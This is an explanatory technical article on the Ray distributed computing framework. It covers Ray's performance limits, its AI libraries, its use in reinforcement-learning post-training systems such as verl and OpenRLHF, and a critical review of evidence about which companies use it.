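Ray takes some time to handle each task, and for tiny tasks this can be longer than the work itself takes. Ray's *Anti-pattern* page on over-parallelizing has a test with 10,000 calls to a function that pauses for ten microseconds and doubles a number. Ordinary Python took 0.17 seconds. Ray took 1.6 seconds when each call was a separate task, and 0.03 seconds when the calls were grouped into ten tasks of 1,000.

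That is roughly 0.16 milliseconds of overhead per task, which is negligible for a photo that takes two seconds to shrink but serious for a task that takes under a millisecond. Faster hardware makes the problem worse, as Yadav and colleagues noted about task systems in general, because each new generation of chips finishes a task sooner while the scheduling overhead remains.

### Full memory and slow copies

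By default, the object store gets 30% of a node's available memory, according to Ray's *Memory Management*, so a node with 200 gigabytes available would have a 60-gigabyte store. When the store runs short of space, Ray first deletes spare copies of objects that other nodes still hold. It starts moving original copies to disk when they fill 80% of the store, or 48 gigabytes in this example. Ray's *Object Spilling* describes this in detail.

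Spilling needs no change to the program, and it can save a job that would otherwise run out of memory, but it slows the job down. At two gigabytes a second, reading 40 gigabytes back from disk takes 20 seconds, and expensive GPUs may sit idle during that time. Ray also can't spill an object while a task is using it. If the disk fills up as well, the program gets an error.

Copying objects between nodes takes time even when memory is plentiful. In *Guidelines for Building Indexes on Partially Cache-Coherent CXL Shared Memory* (2025), researchers replaced Ray 2.37's object store with one in special memory that eight machines could read directly. Sending an object of about 130 megabytes to all eight became 80% faster. A reinforcement learning program ran 49% faster, which suggests Ray's object store had taken up about a third of its running time. Few clusters have that hardware, so the result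 mainly shows how much time a data-heavy program can lose to copying.

Ray has had to move data on GPUs into ordinary memory before sending it, which adds further overhead. Version 2.50 introduced an early release of Ray Direct Transport, which can send data from one GPU to another without using the object store. Ray's current introduction to its core software still labels the feature experimental.

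### The head node

One machine in each cluster, the head node, runs the GCS. If any other node fails, Ray tries to recover its tasks and actors on the remaining machines. If the head node fails, the entire cluster fails by default, according to Ray's *Node Fault Tolerance*. The researchers' 2018 version kept several copies of the central store, and killing one delayed requests by less than 30 milliseconds. By default, Ray now keeps the data in the memory of a single process.

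Users can have the GCS save its data to Redis, a separate database, and reload it after a restart. While the GCS is down, running tasks and actors continue, but Ray can't create new actors or add nodes. According to Ray's *GCS Fault Tolerance*, official support covers only Ray Serve, Ray's library for running models as a service, and only on KubeRay, a tool for running Ray on Kubernetes. Anyone else who uses Redis has to set up a way to detect the failure and restart the head node. A second option, which saves to disk without a separate database, is still an early test version. The practical way to protect a training run is to save the model regularly. A team that saves every hour loses at most an hour of training, plus the time to restart.

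Heavy load can also bring down the head node. *Avatar V* (2026), a paper on AI video, describes a data-processing cluster that outgrew Ray at more than 2,000 nodes. The GCS used over 100 gigabytes of memory and sometimes crashed, which stopped all coordination. The engineers blamed updates that go from every node to every other node, because doubling the cluster can then quadruple the traffic. They tried several settings, but these helped little, so they wrote their own replacement.

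*ExaServe* (2026), a study of running language models on supercomputers, found problems at a much smaller scale. The GCS failed at 512 nodes, and no change to the programs sending requests could prevent it. All requests and answers also passed through the head node, which became the main bottleneck beyond a few hundred nodes.

Anyscale's 10,000-node test differed from the work described in these reports, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Lu measured how quickly a cluster could reserve resources and launch actors, using a nightly build, a daily test version with the latest fixes. The Avatar V team ran a constant stream of data-processing work on an earlier version. Lu and the Avatar V team both attribute the trouble to updates being sent to every node. Ray has probably become much better at starting very large jobs, but it is unclear whether it could now handle the Avatar V workload.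 A team planning to use more than a few hundred nodes should test its own job first.

### Jobs that do not need Ray

Many jobs don't need a single program that creates tasks as it runs. For example, 1,000 photos can be shrunk separately because no photo depends on any other. Slurm, the queueing system at many universities and supercomputer centres, can start 100 separate copies of a normal program and give each one ten photos. Ray is more useful when the program has to act on early results or pass large objects between steps.

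Kubernetes starts packaged programs on a cluster and restarts them when they fail. It is often enough for a web service that runs several identical copies of a model, if each copy fits on one node. Ray can run on top of Kubernetes, so a company may well use Kubernetes to manage the machines and Ray to divide the work within a program.

PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks, has its own tools for spreading training over many GPUs. Those tools may be all a team needs if the data is ready and every GPU does the same work in step. Ray is more useful for reinforcement learning, which combines simulation and training.

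Scientific programmers often prefer MPI. In *ExaServe*, the researchers preferred it for large batches of test questions because it was simpler and faster. One failure stops an entire MPI job, but a team can usually rerun a batch. For a service that had to stay up, the researchers valued Ray's ability to restart failed actors.

Ray also works poorly alongside MPI programs on the same cluster. *Overcoming Orchestration Bottlenecks at Exascale* (2026) points out that Ray has no built-in way to schedule the two together efficiently. Users often have to divide the nodes in advance, say 50 for an MPI weather simulation and 50 for the Ray tasks that analyse its output. If the analysis finishes early, its 50 nodes sit idle while the simulation continues.

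## The AI libraries built on Ray

Ray comes with five libraries for common AI jobs. A programmer who uses them may never write a task or an actor by hand, because the libraries create both. *Chrono::Ray* (2026), a paper on simulating mechanical systems, notes that the libraries offer ready-made templates, but writing tasks and actors directly gives more control.

| Library | What it does | How it uses tasks and actors |
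| --- | --- | --- |
| Ray Data | Prepares data and runs models over large collections of it | Tasks for simple functions, actors for steps that keep a model in memory |
| Ray Train | Trains one model on many GPUs | One actor per training process, usually one per GPU |
| Ray Tune | Tries out different settings for a training run | One actor per trial |
| Ray Serve | Runs models as a service | One actor per copy of the model, plus actors that pass on requests |
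| RLlib | Trains programs by reinforcement learning | Some actors run simulations, others update the model |

### Streaming data through CPUs and GPUs

Ray Data splits a data set into blocks of, say, a few dozen images and passes them through a series of steps. A step that resizes images can use tasks, while a step that captions them works better with actors. Some steps need neither. To keep only part of a data set, for example, Ray selects references to the blocks it needs, without moving the data.

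Early versions of Ray Data finished each step for the whole data set before starting the next, much as Spark does. Suppose a company wants to label 10,000 video clips. CPUs decode each clip into one gigabyte of raw frames, then GPUs run the labelling model. If each step takes an hour for all the clips, running one after the other takes two hours, and the GPUs sit idle for the first hour. The decoded frames also add up to 10,000 gigabytes, so a cluster with less memory than that has to write some of them to disk and read them back.

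With streaming, the GPUs start labelling the first clips while the CPUs decode later ones, so the job takes little more than an hour. If at most 200 decoded clips are waiting at once, they take up no more than 200 gigabytes of memory. Anyscale made streaming the default in Ray 2.4.

Stream-processing systems such as Apache Flink already ran all their steps at once. But they typically give each step a fixed set of long-lived workers, which makes it inefficient to recover from a failure or change the number of workers. Ray Data's designers combined streaming with Spark-style tasks, which are easier to move and repeat, and call the result the streaming batch model.

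Ray Data plans an initial number of blocks for each step, but block sizes can change during a run. For example, a task that decodes a two-hour film can produce many small blocks and pass each one on as soon as it is ready. The GPUs can then start before the whole film is decoded, and the node doesn't have to hold all of it in memory.

When a step has too many workers, Ray Data by default removes only the idle ones, so a step whose workers are all slightly busy keeps them all. *Trident* (2026), an extension of Ray Data 2.46, also marks busy workers for removal and lets them finish their current tasks first. It uses a separate actor to calculate how many workers each step should have, so the rest of the job can continue meanwhile.

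Streaming also matters for training, because machines with GPUs often have too few CPUs to prepare data fast enough. Anyscale says CPU work, such as decoding video, takes up to 65% of each pass through the data in multimodal jobs, which combine several kinds of data. If a pass takes 100 minutes, 65 for preparation and 35 for training, running the two at the same time cuts it to 65 minutes. Doubling the number of CPUs then cuts preparation to 32.5 minutes, so the pass takes 35 minutes and the GPUs stay busy throughout. Anyscale sells a product that runs Ray Data, and its 65% figure is a maximum, so many jobs would gain less.

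Some teams build similar pipelines directly from Ray actors. For the video model in *Summer-22B* (2026), engineers used them to download, process and upload clips. One large run took about 100 hours on 20 nodes with ten GPUs each, or about 20,000 GPU-hours. Each actor overlapped its CPU and GPU work, and the next clips arrived while it was processing the previous ones.

### Training, tuning and serving

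Ray Train starts a group of actors as workers, connects them, and runs the same training program in each. PyTorch does the calculations and combines the results from the different GPUs. After a failure, Ray Train can restart the workers from a saved checkpoint. Ray's *Data Loading and Preprocessing* explains how Ray Data can prepare the data on CPU nodes and split it among the workers. With a million images and eight workers, each worker receives about 125,000 images per pass.

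Ray Tune searches for good hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training, such as how much the model changes after each batch of examples. Trying 20 settings for an hour each on one GPU takes 20 GPU-hours. If Ray Tune stops the worst 15 trials after 15 minutes, the search takes 8.75 GPU-hours. This risks stopping a trial that would have started slowly but finished best.

Ray Serve makes a trained model available to other programs, usually over the web. Each copy of the model is an actor, and Ray Serve can add or remove copies as traffic changes. If one copy handles five requests a second, a service that receives 40 a second at noon needs eight copies and might need only two at night. A voice assistant could combine a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech generator in one service, with a different number of copies of each.

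RLlib is the library closest to the founders' original research. Some of its actors, called environment runners, run a game or other simulation, while others update the model from the results. In *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a test bed for deciding which data centre should run a job, one setup had 16 runners with one CPU each and training batches of 1,024 simulated steps, or 64 per runner. *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (2026) lists RLlib among the frameworks that rely on a separate layer to spread a job over machines, in this case Ray's tasks and actors.

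Language models are much larger than the models RLlib was designed for. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) says that RLlib was limited to neural networks of at most a few hundred megabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so it has to be spread over several GPUs even just to answer questions. Outside teams have written new systems for reinforcement learning on language models, and many of them use Ray's tasks and actors without RLlib.

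### One step of post-training

Post-training is further training of a model after its first large training run. When developers use reinforcement learning for it, they repeat the same four stages hundreds or thousands of times:

1. **Generate.** The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, for example eight answers to each of 64 maths problems. Researchers call this stage the rollout.
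2. **Score.** A program checks the 512 answers. If no simple check exists, a second model can judge them.
3. **Update.** Training changes the model's parameters, also called weights, so that answers with high scores become more likely. In a popular method called GRPO, each score counts relative to the average for the same problem. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25.
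4. **Copy.** The GPUs that generate answers receive the new weights.

In Ray, the whole loop can be very short:

```python
for problems in batches:
    answers = generator.generate.remote(problems)
    scores = scorer.score.remote(answers)
    trainer.update.remote(answers, scores)
    weights = trainer.get_weights.remote()
    ray.get(generator.load_weights.remote(weights))
```

`generator`, `scorer` and `trainer` are actors that the program has already started. The `for` loop repeats the step for each batch of problems. The next two lines request answers and scores, and the `trainer.update` line starts training once both exist. The trainer handles its calls in order, so `get_weights` returns the updated weights. The last line waits until the generator has loaded them. A real system has many generators and trainers, but its main program can look much like this.

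*Announcing Ray Direct Transport* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a working version for a toy problem, in which a small model learns to match arrows to compass directions. The program adds a fourth actor that stores past answers so the model can learn from them more than once.

### Sharing 16 GPUs between two jobs

Suppose a team has 16 GPUs. Eight of them only generate answers, which takes 80 seconds per batch, and the other eight only train, which takes 20 seconds. The groups take turns, so each step lasts 100 seconds and half the total GPU time is idle. The table compares this with three alternatives, ignoring the time for scoring and copying weights.

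| Arrangement | Seconds per step | GPU time in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 generate and 8 train, in turns | 100 | 50% |
| 8 generate and 8 train, at the same time | 80 | 62.5% |
| 13 generate and 3 train, at the same time | 53 | 94% |
| All 16 generate, then all 16 train | 50 | 100% |

If all 16 GPUs share both jobs and the work scales perfectly, generation takes 40 seconds and training takes 10. Running the jobs at the same time on separate groups of GPUs can come close to that 50-second total if the team divides the GPUs well. But the trainers then learn from answers written by an older version of the model, which can make training less stable. *QUEST* (2026) trained a research agent this way, using 16 GPUs for training and 16 for generation, and sent new weights to the generators only after every four updates.

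Generation often takes the largest share of the work. *PEARL* (2026) describes a model learning to fix software. Generation took 81.8% of the running time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as training. If the work had scaled perfectly, the two would have taken equal time with about 18 generating GPUs for each training GPU. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger system, with up to 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training, a ratio of about 4.5 to one.

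Generation rarely scales perfectly, because answers differ in length. If 511 answers finish in 20 seconds and the last one takes 80, adding GPUs doesn't speed up the last one. Discarding it would save time, but *DORA* (2026) notes that the longest answers are often the most valuable for training. Its system keeps several versions of the model running, so a long answer can continue on the version that started it while other GPUs move on. This made training up to 2.12 times faster than having generation and training take turns.

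Agents that use tools cause further delays, because a GPU may be idle while a program runs or a web page loads. *VenusRL* (2026) notes that running generation and training at the same time doesn't remove these pauses between an agent's actions.

GPUs reserved for scoring can also sit idle. In one test in *RollArt* (2025), four of 32 GPUs ran a model that judged answers, and they were busy only 7.4% of the time on average.

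### What the arrangements cost in memory and copying

GPUs shared between training and generation need enough memory for both. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes 1,120 gigabytes at about 16 bytes per parameter, and sixteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes each have 1,280. A second copy of the weights for generation takes another 140 gigabytes, which leaves 20 across the cluster for the intermediate results of every unfinished answer. Systems that share GPUs therefore often move data to ordinary memory between stages, which takes time.

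Training and generation also work best with different layouts, with training usually dividing the model into more pieces. Sheng and colleagues split a seven-billion-parameter model into eight pieces for training, but found that splitting it into two for generation cut generation time by 60%. The GPUs therefore have to rearrange the weights twice in each step.

Separate groups avoid these problems, but the trainers have to send the new weights over the network. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 140 gigabytes per copy. Sheng and colleagues reported that this could take up to 36.4% of a step. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, measured 112 seconds for a model of that size, or 2.5% of their step. Both figures can be right because the share depends on how long the rest of the step takes. A 100-second copy is about 2% of a 75-minute step but a third of a five-minute one,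 so copying time matters more as the other stages get faster.

### OpenRLHF and verl

OpenRLHF and verl are free post-training systems that use Ray. Their developers first tested them on an algorithm that needs four models: the one being trained, a critic that predicts how well an answer will score, a reward model that scores it, and a frozen reference model that keeps the trained model from changing too much. Papers often call the model being trained "the actor", which is unrelated to actors in Ray.

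Hu and colleagues used Ray to place the four models on separate GPUs. DeepSpeed, a training library that works with PyTorch, handled the updates, and vLLM, a free program for running language models, generated the answers. The baseline was DeepSpeed-Chat, which puts all four models on the same GPUs and which Hu and colleagues had tuned and partly repaired. OpenRLHF was 1.8 to 2.5 times faster on Llama 2 models. These are the times in seconds for a batch of 1,024 prompts:

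| Stage | 7B, DeepSpeed-Chat | 7B, OpenRLHF | 70B, DeepSpeed-Chat | 70B, OpenRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating answers | 590 | 263 | 3,473 | 2,253 |
| Copying weights | 66 | 4 | 1,158 | 112 |
| Scoring and related checks | 74 | 33 | 2,013 | 323 |
| Training | 126 | 171 | 3,763 | 1,801 |
| Total | 855 | 471 | 10,407 | 4,489 |

"7B" and "70B" stand for 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. For the smaller model, faster generation accounts for about 85% of the time saved, probably mostly because of vLLM, while training became slower. For the larger model, generation accounts for only about a fifth of the saving, and the other stages also improved a great deal. Giving each model its own GPUs probably mattered much more for the larger model, although the test didn't measure Ray's contribution separately.

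Sheng and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong created verl, which they call HybridFlow in their paper. One controller program, built on Ray, controls when each model runs. It sends only large instructions, such as "generate answers for this batch". The GPUs that hold each model coordinate the small calculations among themselves, because sending every one through the controller would be too slow. Data also moves directly between GPUs. This design makes an algorithm easy to change. The main loop for the four-model method takes eight lines, and a version with an extra model for safety needs only five more.

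With verl, a team can also choose which models share GPUs. In tests with four models of equal size on 16 to 64 GPUs, training was fastest when all four shared every GPU, as in the 16-GPU example above. On larger clusters, giving models separate groups of GPUs was sometimes faster. The best arrangement for a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs gave 64 to the model being trained, 32 to the critic and 16 to each of the other two.

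With the four-model method, verl was on average 3.7 times faster than DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.3 times faster than OpenRLHF and 12.5 times faster than NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner. Across all the tests, it was between 1.53 and 20.57 times faster. The largest gains are weak evidence of verl's own merits, because NeMo-Aligner lacked a standard memory technique that speeds up generation. The tests used 2024 versions of all the systems, and Sheng and colleagues forced every answer to be the same length, so no system had to wait for the longest one. OpenRLHF also runs on Ray, so verl's lead over it comes from better use of the GPUs rather than from Ray.

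### Why frameworks avoid Ray's object store for weights

Ray's object store is a poor way to move large models between GPUs, because the weights have to pass through ordinary memory. In *TensorHub*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent 40 gigabytes between two machines this way in 32 seconds, while a direct transfer between the GPUs took about 0.2 seconds. Transfers of more than 300 gigabytes often crashed because memory ran out.

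For this reason, verl and OpenRLHF use Ray to start and direct the work but send the weights with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. The trainers broadcast the weights to all the generators at once. This is fast, but every GPU has to take part at the same moment, one failure can stop the whole transfer, and generators can't join or leave freely. Prime Intellect, an AI company, stopped broadcasting weights for those reasons and because it was becoming slower for the company's jobs.

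*Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Ray's newer method of sending data directly between GPUs. Each generating GPU works out which pieces of the model it needs and fetches only those from the trainers, whereas in a broadcast it would receive the whole model and discard the rest.

They tested this on Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, on four nodes with eight GPUs each. The broadcast took 64.7 seconds. A first version of the new method took 25 seconds, mainly because the trainers still assembled about 37,000 small pieces one by one. Skipping most of that work cut the time to 5.6 seconds, and overlapping the remaining stages cut it to 3.5. On 48 nodes, the method sent a much larger model, Kimi K2, to four groups of generators in 7.5 seconds. When the researchers deliberately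 stopped a generator, training continued and the generator later rejoined.

TensorHub, a system built by Ye and colleagues at ByteDance, keeps a list of which GPUs hold each version of the weights. A GPU that needs a version copies it directly from one of them. The system stores an extra copy only when a version that is still needed would otherwise disappear. On 1,024 GPUs, TensorHub cut the time GPUs spent waiting for weights by a factor of up to 6.7 compared with NCCL. ByteDance uses it in production.

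vLLM (2026) has also taken over part of this work. Most post-training systems had written their own, nearly identical code for loading new weights into vLLM, so its developers added a standard way to do it.

### Newer systems that keep or replace parts of Ray

Hao and colleagues list verl, SkyRL, slime and NeMo-RL among the popular post-training systems that use Ray. LoongSage, a newer system for training agents, also has a single controller and runs its GPU programs as Ray actors. *LoongSage* (2026) explains that the system sends these actors a few large instructions instead of many small ones because every call through Ray adds some delay. The controller holds no part of the model, so engineers can check the state of a long job in one place. The robot-learning system in *Zetta ζ* (2026) runs both the simulated environments and the model that controls the robot as Ray actors, and uses Ray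 to tie each worker to particular hardware.

The GCS has also delayed very large post-training jobs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on the model, reports that the GCS couldn't keep up when a job on more than 3,000 GPUs started huge numbers of actors at once. Startup took 25 to 49 minutes and sometimes failed. NVIDIA cut actor registrations by 40%, partly by using tasks for short-lived work, and Anyscale released fixes in Ray 2.55. The report supports Anyscale's claim that Ray has become better at starting large jobs, since it comes from a Ray user.

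Other problems at this scale come from the software that runs on Ray. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the problems the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre had when it ran verl on thousands of GPUs. Copies of the generation program on the same node sometimes picked the same network port at random and collided, and default settings meant for small clusters failed. Loading the model from disk once and then sending it over the network made startup faster and runs more stable.

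Agents pose a different problem because they may run for a long time, use outside software and fail independently of the training job. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a system that keeps verl for training but runs the agents as separate Kubernetes jobs or local processes. A small control program tracks each agent and collects its record when the agent finishes. An agent can therefore keep running if the process that requested it stops.

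TensorHub moves weights and Agent Lightning runs agents, two post-training jobs that Ray could otherwise do. Teams choose Ray mostly to start and coordinate the different programs, a job that is harder to hand to a specialised tool.

### Ray beside Kubernetes, PyTorch and vLLM

*An Open Source Stack for AI Compute* (Nishihara, 2025) describes a common combination of free software: Kubernetes, Ray, PyTorch and vLLM. In post-training, Kubernetes might provide 16 nodes. Ray starts the trainers and generators on them, PyTorch updates the weights, and vLLM generates the answers. vLLM's *RLHF NCCL* divides the work the same way on three GPUs. Ray places the programs, one GPU trains the model, and vLLM generates answers on the other two.

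In practice, the roles of Kubernetes and Ray overlap because both schedule work. Kubernetes may have a record of a node's GPU type, but a Ray program also needs that information to place its actors well. Kim and Oakes (2025), engineers at Google and Anyscale, described joint work on label-based scheduling, which lets a program choose nodes by features such as GPU type.

The research systems above broadly support Nishihara's account of what Ray does, though he has an obvious interest in presenting it as one of the standard layers. Teams can replace the other layers. The Nemotron engineers used Slurm to start their job, and LoongSage uses SGLang instead of vLLM to generate answers. Both still use Ray to coordinate the work.

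## Who uses Ray and how far the usage figures can be trusted

Anyone can download Ray without telling Anyscale, so nobody has a complete list of its users. The best evidence is in companies' own technical papers, where they describe what they run on Ray. Talks at Anyscale's conferences often add useful numbers, but Anyscale hosts the events and publishes the summaries. A company's name on one of Anyscale's lists is much weaker evidence, because the same list can include a company with one small team on Ray and a company that trains all its models with it.

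### The four model families in Anyscale's announcement

In its July 2026 statement on the sale, Anyscale wrote that developers use Ray to build many leading model families, including GLM, Nemotron, Composer and MAI. The developers' own reports support this for all four, but mostly for reinforcement learning rather than pre-training, the first large training run.

GLM comes from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company. *GLM-4.5* (2025) says the model's developers wrote slime, a post-training system, and used Ray to assign work to GPUs. For maths and coding problems, they ran training and generation on the same GPUs. Agents can take a long time over each task, so they ran on separate GPUs and could keep working while the model trained. According to LMSYS's *slime* (2025), one setting switches between the two arrangements, and moving a `ray.get` call changes whether training waits for new answers.

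The evidence for newer GLM models is less direct. *GLM-5* (2026) describes slime as the training software but doesn't mention Ray in that description. The slime project page lists six GLM releases, from 4.5 to 5.2, as trained with slime. Ray's role in the later ones therefore depends on slime still using Ray. This is very likely, because Hao and colleagues listed slime among Ray-based systems in 2026.

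NVIDIA's reports on its Nemotron models name Ray. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), one Ray cluster held the training workers, the generators, the practice environments and the models that judged answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning on a Ray-based system. For the largest model, Ultra, NVIDIA's engineers cut the GCS's slow startup to ten minutes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* attributes 92% of the software failures in reinforcement learning to generation and the tools the model was using. The other 8% covers everything else, including Ray, although a fault in Ray could also show up as a generation timeout.

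Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Ray more narrowly. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes four separate services, and the one that trains the model is built on Ray and PyTorch. Another company, Fireworks AI, generated the answers, and Cursor's own platform ran the coding environments. Cursor used Ray's object store to hold finished answers until the trainers were ready. When engineers changed the code, each actor finished its current requests before a new one replaced it, so the job could continue. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, so the report is evidence of Ray's use only in the training that Cursor added.

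Some developers get Ray as part of another system. *Motif 3* (2026) used in-house software for pre-training, then chose NVIDIA's Ray-based NeMo RL for reinforcement learning. A developer like this counts as a Ray user but may never have compared Ray with anything else.

### Microsoft AI's job on 4,864 chips

Microsoft AI is the Microsoft division that trains the MAI family of models. Its *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the four and describes Ray running both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

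Its engineers decided that existing open-source reinforcement learning systems, including OpenRLHF and verl, couldn't support the training they wanted to run on several thousand GPUs. They wrote their own system, called Rocket, but still built it from Ray actors. A controller actor sends out problems, a second group of actors manages the attempts at each problem, and a third group runs the individual attempts, including any tool use.

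Rocket first requests 16 answers to a problem. If the share of correct answers falls within a chosen range, it requests 128 more. Otherwise it drops the problem, because a model learns little from problems that it always or never solves. A dropped problem therefore uses 16 answers instead of 144, or 11% as many.

The largest job used 4,864 GPUs, with 4,096 for generating answers and 768 for training. At that size, copies of the generation program crash or hang regularly. Rocket retries a failed request on another copy. A monitor counts the live actors of each type and restarts the whole job if too few remain.

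Ray handled only part of this. Kubernetes kept track of the machines, and a program called Kueue controlled which jobs could start. Ray then ran the work inside each job, while SGLang generated the answers and Microsoft AI's own software planned how to move the weights.

Ray also needed extra software to run quickly at this scale. In *Ray Summit 2026*, Anyscale's account of its August conference, Philip Wang (2026) summarised a talk by three Microsoft AI engineers. Creating actors took 42.6 seconds with 8,000 workers and 89.4 seconds with 32,000. The engineers wrote an add-on called RELAY that groups messages to Ray's control service, and creation then took 33 to 35 seconds at every size they tested. With 32,000 workers, the slowest 1% of calls had taken at least 55.3 seconds, and RELAY cut that to about 3.6 seconds.

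According to Wang's summary, RELAY made actor creation 2.85 times faster at 32,000 workers, but the measured times it gives work out to a speedup of at most 2.7. The error hardly matters here, but it is a reason to rely on the measured times in such summaries rather than the multiples.

Microsoft AI's report is good evidence that Ray can coordinate very large training jobs. It doesn't show how much time or money Ray saved, because Microsoft AI published no comparison with the same job run on other software.

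### Before and after at Torc and Capital One

Talks at the August conference are better sources for before-and-after figures. Felix Heide, head of AI at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, described replacing five separate training systems with one Ray cluster on Anyscale's paid product. The cluster prepares data, trains models and runs simulations.

Heide's figures, as Wang reported them, were:

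- GPUs were busy about 90% of the time, up from 30 to 40%.
- Each pass through the training data was 3 to 3.4 times faster, on cheaper hardware.
- Each training job could use 20 times more data.
- The simulator covered a billion miles a week.

The first two figures are consistent with each other. A GPU that is busy 90% of the time does 2.25 to 3 times as much work as one that is busy 30 to 40% of the time, if it works equally fast while busy. So most of the faster training probably came from GPUs no longer waiting for data. But Torc changed its hardware and merged five systems at the same time, and a single well-designed system without Ray might also have kept the GPUs busy. The figures show that the project as a whole worked, but not how much of the gain came from Ray.

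Capital One, an American bank, had a similar problem with a model that learns from customers' financial histories. The data held more than 500 million records and totaled 3.5 terabytes. One pass through it took 32 hours, mostly because the data loaded too slowly. The bank's engineers rebuilt the system with Ray Data, Ray Train and Ray Tune, using 64 GPU workers and running up to 200 tuning experiments at once. Tuning had taken three to five days and now took about four hours.

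Wang called this 16 times faster, although cutting three to five days to four hours is a speedup of 18 to 30 times. The more serious problem is that the old and new searches probably did different amounts of work. Ray Tune stopped weak experiments early, which saves time on any hardware, and Wang didn't say how many GPUs the old system used. There is also no new time for the 32-hour pass, which would have been the fairest comparison.

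Spotify said in its talk that its internal AI platform used more than a million GPU-hours a month, equal to about 1,370 GPUs running day and night, and ran roughly 21,000 language-model jobs. GPU use had grown 30-fold in a year while the number of teams had grown 2.5-fold, so the growth came mostly from teams doing more computing rather than from new teams.

Periodic Labs, which trains AI for scientific research, reported training 4.5 times faster than open-source alternatives. That figure doesn't measure Ray's effect separately, because the comparison covers Periodic's whole system. Periodic uses Ray to coordinate the system, but it also wrote its own software for the reinforcement learning loop and for running models.

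### OpenAI then and now

OpenAI is the most famous company associated with Ray, and the evidence that it uses Ray is good but old. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, discussed Ray on stage with Nishihara at Anyscale's 2022 conference. "We're using it to train our largest models," he said, according to BigDATAwire's *AnyScale Bolsters Ray, the Super-Scalable Framework Used to Train ChatGPT* (2023). He added that use had spread from training to data processing and to scheduling work across machines. According to Anyscale's summary of the conference, OpenAI had chosen Ray as the base for the distributed part of a rewritten platform.

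Brockman was describing his own company's system, so there is little reason to doubt that OpenAI relied on Ray in 2022. It is less clear which models this covered. BigDATAwire included those behind ChatGPT, but the remarks it quotes don't name a model. Edward Oakes, a founding engineer at Anyscale, told the podcast Talk Python To Me (2026) in April 2026 that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with Ray. He thought the same was true of GPT-4 but wasn't sure. Oakes has worked on Ray since about 2019, so his uncertainty is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of confident claims about GPT-4 from people outside OpenAI.

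OpenAI may have since built its own replacement for at least part of what Ray did. A job advertisement online in June 2026, OpenAI's *Training, Process Management Engineer*, describes a team that builds a "distributed OS" to launch, coordinate and supervise the processes in a training run. The engineers write it mainly in Rust, a programming language known for speed, and it has to serve everything from one researcher's experiments to the company's largest runs. OpenAI warns applicants that ready-made approaches often fail at its scale. The advertisement doesn't mention Ray.

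That is suggestive but not conclusive, because Ray could still run on top of the new system or handle other work, such as data preparation. But Microsoft AI and NVIDIA use Ray mainly to launch and supervise processes. Anyscale also left GPT out of the model families it named in July 2026, although it would have had good reason to list OpenAI first if it could. OpenAI probably no longer depends on Ray for its largest training runs, and the safest description is that it used Ray in 2022.

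Cohere, another language-model company, described how it used Ray at the same 2022 conference. It trained models on Google's TPUs, chips that do a similar job to GPUs. Ray split each batch of examples among the machines, and the program collected the results with a single line of code. The talk doesn't show what Cohere runs now.

### Companies with thinner evidence

Uber falls somewhere in the middle. When Ray joined the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025, Zhitao Li, a director of engineering at Uber, called it "a core part of our AI platform" and said Uber used it for model training, tuning and data processing. Li's statement, published in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025), includes no figures for size, cost or speed. Two years earlier, Nishihara made a larger claim, telling SiliconANGLE (2023) that Uber ran all its deep learning on Ray. Li's description is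 the better guide because Li works at Uber.

The same announcement quotes Joe Spisak, a product director at Meta, who praised Ray in his role as a board member of the PyTorch Foundation. He didn't say that Meta uses Ray, but readers who skim such announcements for company names could easily count Meta as a user.

ByteDance has much better evidence, in its researchers' published tests of verl.

Anyscale's founders are the source for most of the other well-known companies said to use Ray. In October 2025, Nishihara and colleagues listed companies whose work with Ray would feature at that year's conference, including xAI, Thinking Machines, Perplexity, Netflix, Apple, Tencent, JPMorgan and BMW. They also named Ant Group, Uber and Pinterest as early users. A place on the programme suggests that someone at the company uses Ray for something, but the list gives no details of what xAI or Apple runs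 on Ray, or how much of either company's work depends on it.

### What 237 million downloads means

The Linux Foundation reported in October 2025 that Ray had been downloaded more than 237 million times and had over 39,000 stars on GitHub, where developers work on its code. It didn't explain how it had counted the downloads. Neither Anyscale's nor Nscale's July 2026 announcement included a newer total for either.

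A download of Python software normally means that a computer has fetched a copy of the package from a public server, often with no person involved. Many companies test each code change on a fresh machine, which installs all the required packages again and then deletes them.

If a company's 20 engineers make a total of 40 changes a day, and the company tests each change on five fresh machines that each download Ray, that produces 200 downloads a day, or 50,000 over 250 working days. Installing another package that requires Ray usually downloads Ray as well, so some downloads may come from people who don't know they have it.

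Download counts can also understate real use. A company can download Ray once, save it in a disk image and copy that image to 1,000 nodes. It can also install Ray from its own copy of the public server. A huge cluster may therefore add one download while a small team's tests add thousands.

Ray's 237 million downloads far exceed its number of users. Nscale wrote of "tens of thousands of developers" in the wider open-source community. If 50,000 people used Ray, the total would come to about 4,700 downloads each. Nscale's phrase is vague and the downloads built up over years, but automated downloads must account for most of the total.

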